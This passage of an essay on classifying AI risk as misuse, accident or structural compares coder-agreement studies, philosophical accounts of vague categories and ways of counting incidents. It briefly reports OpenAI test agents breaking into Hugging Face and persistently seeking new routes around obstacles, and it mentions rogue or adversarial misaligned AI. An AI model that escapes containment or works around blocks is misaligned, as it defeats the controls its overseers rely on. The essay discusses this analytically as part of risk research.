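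Agreement was higher in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. Two of Anthropic's AI models did most of the coding, following written rules.

| Study | What the coders labelled | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Kind of risk, from 24 types | 0.88 to 0.90 (kappa) |
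| Allmendinger and colleagues | Where the harm arises | 0.73 to 0.80 (kappa) |
| Jiao and colleagues | Kind of harm | 0.73 (alpha) |
| Jiao and colleagues | Kind of failure | 0.67 (alpha) |

In both studies, the coders agreed more about what the harm was than about where it came from. One study's category "where the harm arises" records whether the harm comes from the AI system's capabilities, its interaction with people or its wider effects on society, which is the closest that study comes to recording cause. The gap in agreement in the study of children is small enough that chance could explain some of it. The two studies also used different labels and coders, so they don't show that AI models are better at this than people.

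A common rule of thumb is that an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, while one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their findings about failures as provisional. They found the lowest agreement on a few contested distinctions, including the one between improper and malicious use. In one case, which they classified as malicious use, pupils at a Spanish secondary school used an app to make fake nude images of classmates. If a pupil said he had meant it as a joke, a coder would have to decide whether to believe him, and then whether such a cruel joke counts as malice anyway.

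The coders also had to choose one failure for each incident. If there were several, they chose the one closest to the harm. At a school near Baltimore, an AI system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The researchers classified this as a failure of reliability. They noted that nobody had to confirm the alarm before armed police responded, but they didn't count that as a failure. A rule like this helps coders agree, but it directs attention to the last step in the chain, which is the drawback Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained about.

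The high agreement scores in Allmendinger and colleagues' study don't show that coders can separate misuse from accidents, because none of the labels records intent. The two AI models also come from the same company, so they could have agreed because of shared biases. The researchers partly addressed this by having a person label 100 incidents. The person and the main model reached a kappa of 0.92 across all the labels, so the agreement wasn't limited to the two models.

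### Why might two coders disagree?

One coder might call the Uber crash an accident while another calls it structural. They may be missing a fact, since outsiders don't know how much Uber's engineers worried about competitors. They may have understood the rules differently, with one looking for the last cause before the crash and the other for the most important one. Or the crash may belong in both categories, but each coder could choose only one.

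An agreement score can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose 35 of 100 incidents are clearly misuse, 35 are clearly accidents and 30 are both. If two coders label the clear cases correctly and toss a coin for each of the others, they will agree on an average of 15 of those 30, and so on 85 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is 0.70. Kappa would be the same if each of the 30 was either misuse or an accident, but the coders guessed because the reports left out the facts needed to classify them. It would also be the same if the reports were complete, but the coders guessed because the rules didn't cover those 30.

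Missing facts are the easiest explanation to check, because coders can record what they don't know. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Agent Incident Registry* for 487 reported events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. They marked missing facts as unknown and separately flagged 113 records in which the AI's causal role was debatable. They found that 33 per cent of the events in which an agent acted led to real harm, and that this figure would stay between 27 and 42 per cent however the debatable records were resolved. They don't report an agreement score, because their second reviewer could see the first one's labels.

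The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, allows for missing facts in a similar way. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by the database's editors, describes a scheme in which coders mark the technical cause of a failure as "known" or "potential". The editors think some uncertainty is unavoidable when coders rely on public reports, which often leave out technical details.

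Researchers can test whether unclear rules cause disagreements by changing the rules and asking people to label the same incidents again. For example, the AI Incident Database lists both Meta and hackers who exploited one of its AI systems as "deployers" of that system. Allmendinger and colleagues, who use the European Union's legal definition of a deployer, disagree. Agreeing on a definition would settle this, whereas learning more about the hackers would not.

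Clearer rules can also increase agreement without making the categories more distinct. If the rule called every mixed case an accident, two careful coders would agree perfectly about the 100 imaginary incidents, although 30 would still be both misuse and accidents. So if agreement rises after the rules change, the old rules were probably unclear, but the two categories may still overlap.

Researchers could look for overlap by letting coders choose more than one label. If two people independently marked the same incident as both misuse and an accident, that would be much better evidence of overlap than if they disagreed about which it was. Jiao and colleagues allowed only one kind of failure per incident, so their scores can't provide this evidence. *The AI risk repository* can't either, because its label "other" combines risks that could arise with or without intent with risks whose sources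 didn't specify intent. The 31 per cent of power-concentration risks with that label could be mostly of either kind.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) nevertheless write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently because the available categories overlap and serve different purposes. They add that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes on the assumption that this will happen. The Grok case makes their view plausible, since the images may have involved both misuse and an accident. But that conclusion comes from examining the event in detail, and agreement scores alone wouldn't support it.

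A vague border would be harder still to detect. Two coders could have every relevant fact and the same rules and still hesitate over whether a reckless joke was malicious. One sign would be that the same person often gave a different answer when asked again months later. A new rule could settle which label coders use, but only by creating a sharp border that wasn't there before.

### Harms that never become incidents

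All of these incident studies depend on someone noticing an event and reporting it. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches hundreds of millions of news and other records for AI incidents. The system counts a report as an incident only if the report identifies a main actor, an AI system, a type of incident, and a time or place. This rule is sensible because the software needs these details to tell whether two reports describe the same event, but it favours sudden harms over slow ones. The arrest of Braselton's police chief would probably qualify, while the spread of cameras across thousands of towns might not, because it has no single actor or date.

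Paeth and colleagues say that their database accepts harms spread over thousands of people, even if no individual can show any damage, but that these are perhaps the hardest incidents to analyse and compare. Even a harm with known victims can be hard to record as an event. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear exactly when the algorithm became part of the process, or when the harm ended for families whose children were taken into care.

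Other harms leave nobody in a position to report them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the companies running AI systems may be unable to detect diffuse effects, which leaves the people affected to notice and report them. A woman who finds out that a policeman has been tracking her car can do that. But a driver who pays a cent more for petrol because two pricing programs have stopped undercutting each other has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

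Even among reported harms, the share due to each cause depends on what counts as one incident. The Grok images could be one entry, with the same weight as the bag of crisps, or 3 million entries, in which case misuse would far outnumber every other cause in the database. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an unsolved problem, both when a failure recurs and when one model harms many people.

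These gaps probably inflate the agreement scores. Coders are tested on events that somebody recognised as harmful and could describe, so they never see many of the cases that would be hardest to classify. The gaps also make a low count of structural harms in an incident database poor evidence that such harms are rare.

*The AI risk repository* is less affected by this problem because it collects risks that people have written about, whether or not they have happened. Concentration of power appears in 41 per cent of its sources and competition between developers or states in 21 per cent. But these figures measure how often authors mention a risk, not how often the harm occurs. To find slow harms that have already happened, researchers need other kinds of data. For example, the evidence that pricing software raised margins at German petrol stations came from comparing stations' prices over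 several years, not from incident reports.

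## Are categories with overlapping or vague borders still useful?

Categories can have clear borders and still be of little use. If AI incidents were sorted by day of the week, nearly every sudden incident would fall on exactly one day, and two coders who read the same report would rarely disagree. But knowing that a car crashed on a Tuesday doesn't help anyone prevent the next crash. Misuse, accident and structural risk have much messier borders, so the case for keeping them depends on whether people can learn something from them that they couldn't learn from a tidier scheme.

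### A heap of safety tests

Suppose a developer who tests a chatbot for 1,000 hours before releasing it has been careful. One hour can't make the difference between care and carelessness, so a developer who tests for 999 hours has been careful too. The same goes for 998 hours. Repeating this step 1,000 times leads to the conclusion that a developer who did no testing was also careful.

Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, and the classic version asks how many grains of wheat make a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the argument needs a series of cases ordered along a scale that determines whether a word applies. The steps must be tiny, and the word must be true at one end of the series and false at the other. "Careless" meets these conditions when the scale is hours of testing. "Unethical" does too, since making a cruel joke slightly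 less cruel rarely makes it acceptable. So incompetence has a vague boundary, and so does misuse if it means unethical use.

Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Epistemicists think there is a sharp line, perhaps between 412 hours and 411, that nobody can discover. Supervaluationists think people could reasonably draw the line in many places, and that a statement is true if it holds wherever they draw it. Few conclude that vague words are useless, partly because people use them successfully all the time.

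Supervaluationism suggests a practical way to count vague cases. Suppose 35 of 100 incidents are clearly misuse, 50 clearly aren't and 15 are borderline. Wherever an analyst draws the line, it is true that at least a third were misuse and false that most were. Whether 40 per cent were misuse depends on the line, so an analyst who gives that figure should explain where hers is. Kumar's team did much the same when they gave a range for the share of AI agent incidents that led to real harm.

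Some cases only look vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes borderline cases that better evidence could settle from those that no evidence could. For example, a snake's tail begins where the ribs end, even though it may seem to have no definite starting point. Better evidence could likewise have settled whether Uber's operator was unusually careless.

Lawmakers can't always wait for the evidence, and they can replace a vague word with a sharp line, such as treating everyone under 18 as a child. Nobody can prove such a line correct, but people can judge whether it is simple, useful and close to ordinary usage. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, tied safety incidents to harms such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. That threshold was precise, but an accident that killed 99 people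 could have fallen below it. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version instead uses California's list of dangerous events, which includes some that haven't hurt anyone yet.

### Clusters without sharp edges

A vague category can also support predictions. Richard Boyd, an American philosopher, explained how in the late 1980s with his theory of homeostatic property clusters. Most cats have fur, four legs and a taste for meat. A hairless cat with three legs is still a cat, because none of these properties is essential. They tend to occur together because cats share ancestors and grow in similar ways, so someone who sees whiskers behind a sofa can predict that the animal has claws. Boyd called a cluster homeostatic when causes like these keep its properties together.

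Misuse plausibly works the same way. A person who wants to cause harm tends to hide what he is doing, choose the victim he can hurt most, and look for another method when someone blocks the first, because all three serve his aim. The police chief of Braselton, for example, secretly tracked his former girlfriend.

A faulty program doesn't hide its fault or look for a way around a repair. Uber's software would have made the same mistake with any other pedestrian it kept reclassifying. Structural harms suggest a third prediction, that removing one person or firm changes little because another soon does the same thing.

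OpenAI's agents are an awkward case for the accident category. Their break-in at Hugging Face was an accident, but they kept trying new routes when old ones failed. An engineer who expected them to behave like a faulty brake would have prepared badly. This is a good reason to split accidents into misalignment and mistakes, as Google DeepMind does. Shah and colleagues say the key driver of misalignment is that the AI system is an adversary, while the key driver of mistakes is that the world is complex.

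These clusters are still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by checking incident records to see whether malicious users return after a fix more often than faults recur.

All three labels would fail stricter accounts of scientific categories anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists two requirements that some philosophers set. If two kinds overlap, one must contain the other, as mammals include cats. There must also be no smooth transition between kinds. Chlorine atoms have 17 protons and argon atoms have 18, and no atom has a number in between. Misuse and accidents fail the first requirement because the Grok images may have been both, and misuse fails the second because jokes can be more or less malicious.

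John Dupré rejects both demands. He thinks the world is complex enough to contain many real groupings that cut across one another. Florists sell calla lilies as lilies, though botanists put them in a different genus, and both classifications are based on real similarities between plants.

Boyd's theory has critics too. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, accept that the theory is becoming the received view but argue that it neglects many kinds that scientists use. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, argues that being one of Boyd's property clusters is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a natural kind. Neither objection matters much for AI safety, because an engineer can leave open whether misuse is a natural kind as long as its properties occur together often enough to guide her.

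A more serious problem is that these are categories of human conduct. Boyd (1991) observed that philosophers had come to treat almost every category as a natural kind unless it was clearly arbitrary. In the same exchange, Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, warmly welcomed the theory of clusters but resisted extending natural kinds to human ones. His caution seems right here, because people, unlike chlorine, can respond to the way others classify them. A company that expects lighter treatment for accidents has a reason to describe its decisions as accidents, and perhaps to keep fewer records of what it knew.

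### Is a whale a fish?

Two essays by bloggers in the rationalist community around LessWrong argue about how freely people can draw categories. In *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014), Scott Alexander imagines telling King Solomon that whales aren't fish. Solomon could reply that his word for fish covers whatever swims in the sea, and that the ministry in charge of fishing boats should deal with whales. Alexander thinks Solomon's category differs from the biologists' but isn't false, because Solomon has his facts right and is grouping animals for a different purpose.

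Zack M. Davis replied in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) that a category is useful because it lets people infer what they haven't seen from what they have. Someone told that a whale is a fish will wrongly expect it to have gills. Dolphins belong to two real clusters, animals shaped for swimming and animals that breathe air and feed their young on milk. People can choose which cluster to talk about, but their choice doesn't change which properties go together.

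Davis wrote in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context* that he had meant the essay as a "stealth reply" to Alexander, among others. He thought people were getting the philosophy of language wrong for political convenience, particularly in arguments about transgender people, and he left the politics out to address the philosophy. Alexander added a clarification to his own essay in December 2019.

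The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. For Solomon's purpose, it matters more that catching whales takes a boat than that whales produce milk, but his purpose isn't what makes the boat necessary. If he had put camels in the same ministry, his sailors couldn't have helped manage them. So a classification of AI risks can be good for one purpose and bad for another, and nobody can make it good for a purpose just by choosing it.

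### Choosing remedies, writing laws and explaining the danger

DeepMind's researchers chose their categories to help them choose remedies. To counter misuse, they propose training models to refuse harmful requests, restricting dangerous abilities to vetted users, and protecting the model from theft. For mistakes, they suggest releasing systems in stages, keeping them out of extremely high-stakes situations, and adding programs that check whether an action is safe. To guard against misalignment, they would supervise training more closely and limit what the finished system can access in case it is still misaligned.

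Overlap between the categories does little harm. A doctor can treat a patient for both asthma and a broken leg without deciding which is the real problem. Shah's team likewise recommends that when a harm mixes two areas, developers should mainly use the remedies for each, though some combinations may need remedies of their own.

Overlap can be harmless in law too. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths and injuries that result when someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one. A death that involved both would fit two categories, but the deadline would be the same. The European Union allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. If an AI system wrecked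 a power grid and killed someone, a company could meet both deadlines by reporting within two days.

Two categories may be enough to explain AI risk to newcomers. In a comment on Krueger's post, Steven Byrnes described two cases in which an AI system kills everyone. In the first, the people who turned it on didn't want it to, and in the second, they did. He finds that newcomers assume he means the second, even after he has told them 25 times that he doesn't. Rob Bensinger called the distinction between harms that developers intended and those they didn't "very natural", and said it is clearest when people also consider lesser disasters, such as a lasting dictatorship.

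Bensinger also proposed a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to become dictator with an AI system he can't control, the result counts as an accident, because what he wanted doesn't affect what the system does. This is a convincing explanation of the danger but a weaker guide to prevention, since keeping the system away from him would also have prevented the disaster.

Krueger rejects the dichotomy but allowed that it was probably a useful simplification in the 2016 paper on accidents. He worried that without the structural part, listeners would think either of a film in which a machine becomes conscious and rebels, or of ordinary bugs. None of the three had evidence beyond personal experience. An experiment could give newcomers different explanations and then ask what they think the danger is.

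### Totals that add up to 140

Overlap matters much more when analysts count incidents by category. Suppose that of 100 incidents, 30 involve only misuse, 30 are only accidents and 40 are both. The share of each category depends on how the analyst counts the 40.

| Rule for the mixed cases | Misuse | Accident | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as accidents, as Bensinger suggests | 30 | 70 | 100 |
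| Count them as misuse | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Count half of each under each heading | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Count them under both headings | 70 | 70 | 140 |

A newspaper could report from the same records that most AI harm is accidental, that most is deliberate, or that the two are equally common. Each headline would be accurate under its own rule for classifying incidents, but would mislead readers who weren't told the rule. The share of AI risk that is structural is even harder to interpret. Incentives may have contributed to 60 of the 100 incidents, but most of those 60 would also be misuse or accidents, so those two categories wouldn't be limited to the other 40.

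Dividing a budget by category leads to a similar mistake. Suppose a charity can prevent all misuse for £5 million and all accidents for another £5 million, and each of the 40 mixed incidents needed both causes. Either project alone would prevent 70 of the 100 incidents, at about £71,000 each. The second project would then prevent only the remaining 30, at about £167,000 each. If the charity split its money by category because each seemed to account for 70 incidents, it would count the 40 mixed incidents twice and expect to prevent 140.

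The charity should therefore compare projects rather than categories, and ask what each project would add to those it has already funded. A category can still help the charity notice a kind of project it hasn't considered.

### Neglect and blame

A category can also make it easier to set a problem aside. DeepMind had a sensible reason to leave structural risks out of its paper, since a developer can't create new institutions alone. Shah and colleagues add that each of these risks often needs its own approach. They also expect some of their technical work to help, since a government can more easily regulate how AI systems behave if developers know how to train them to meet a given standard.

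The paper leaves out mistakes for a different reason, which is that ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from them unlikely. Companies employ engineers who know how to do that work. It is less clear who will deal with structural risks. If every developer leaves them to governments and every government fears falling behind its rivals, each can have a good reason to do nothing.

Giving structural risks their own chapter may help them get coverage. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues has about 12 pages on systemic risks, almost as many as on malfunctions (13) but less than half as many as on malicious use (26). The systemic part covers only jobs and human autonomy, though, with no chapter on monopoly or surveillance.

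Labels can also shift blame, because "accident" and "structural" both sound like excuses to some people. One commenter on Krueger's post noted that some car insurers say "collision" instead and decide separately who was at fault. He suggested "disaster" for AI. Bensinger objected that a deliberate massacre would also be a disaster, so the word would lose the distinction that newcomers need. The insurers' practice is still a good one, because it lets an investigator call an event a "data breach" and report separately who knew what.

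The online essay collection *Carving / Clustering Reality* includes *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, a sequel that Davis published in 2021. A fair example of such deception would be a company that knowingly releases a dangerous product and calls the result an accident, even if the word is technically correct.

### Four causes, several labels or three scores

One alternative is to use more categories. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors divided catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and matched these to intentional, environmental, accidental and internal causes. The scheme gives races among developers their own category, and it separates a careless company from a system with its own aims. The categories still overlap. In one of the paper's examples, a company saves money on security because it is in a race, and its AI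 system leaks to a criminal. The scheme also has no obvious place for a monopolist in a market with room for only one firm, because a monopolist has no competitors to race.

Another option is to keep the three labels but let each case have more than one. This records overlap and takes little extra work, but it doesn't show how strongly each label applies. The number-plate network would get all three, because a few officers stalked people, some councils rushed and the cameras made searching easy. The Grok images might also get all three, though malice played a far larger part in them.

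The table below uses scores to show that difference. A 0 means that a factor played no part, a 1 that it contributed to some of the harm, and a 2 that much of the harm would probably not have happened without it. A question mark means that the evidence is weak. The scores are rough judgements, and someone else might score several factors differently.

| Case | One label and its remedy | Malice | Error | Incentive | Remedies the label drops |
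| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monopoly | Structural: cap the price | 0 | 0 | 2 | None |
| Surveillance | Structural: limit how long any police force keeps plate data | 1 | 1 | 2 | Audit searches, prosecute stalkers, and check alerts before stopping a driver |
| Uber crash | Accident: fix the software and the brakes | 0 | 2 | 1? | Review every company's safety plan before it tests on public roads |
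| Grok images | Misuse: prosecute the users | 2 | 2 | 1? | Block requests to undress real people, and hold every developer to the same rule |
| Hugging Face break-in | Accident: improve training and containment | 0 | 2 | ? | Make all developers stop a test after a warning, if pressure to release turns out to be a cause |

Using a single label for each case leaves out a useful remedy in every case except the monopoly. The omission matters most for the Grok images, because prosecutors would have to find thousands of users one at a time, while a block would have prevented most of the pictures. For surveillance, using a single label leaves out the remedies for individual abuse.

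A good investigator might think of these remedies without any scores. The NTSB treated the Uber crash as an accident and still made recommendations to Arizona. The scores are more useful to people with less time or expertise, because seeing an empty column reminds them to look. For instance, the question mark beside Hugging Face is a prompt to ask whether OpenAI's staff felt pressure to finish the tests.

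Some readers will be tempted to add up the scores and claim that incentives account for 6 of the 16 points in the table. That would bring back the problem with percentages and give the price of a product the same weight as the death of a pedestrian.

Scores also take more work than labels. If each judgement takes five minutes, a coder could label the 1,901 incidents in Allmendinger's study in about 160 hours, but would need 475 hours to give each one three scores. Adding a second coder to check agreement would bring the total to 950 hours. Volunteers at the AI Incident Database already can't keep up with the work of classification. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of its classification schemes to the whole database.

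Agreement would probably suffer as well. If two coders agree on each of the three scores 80 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, they will agree on all three for only 51 per cent of incidents. None of the coding studies tested scores of this kind, so the real figure could be higher or lower. But with separate scores, readers could at least see which ones were unreliable. If the coders agreed about malice and error but hardly ever about incentives, readers would know to distrust only the incentive scores.

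It would take less work to allow several labels per incident and score only the serious incidents. The NTSB spent about 20 months investigating the Uber crash, so assigning three scores would have added almost no work. Volunteers with only one news article about a chatbot would mostly be guessing, and would nearly always have to put a question mark in the incentive column.
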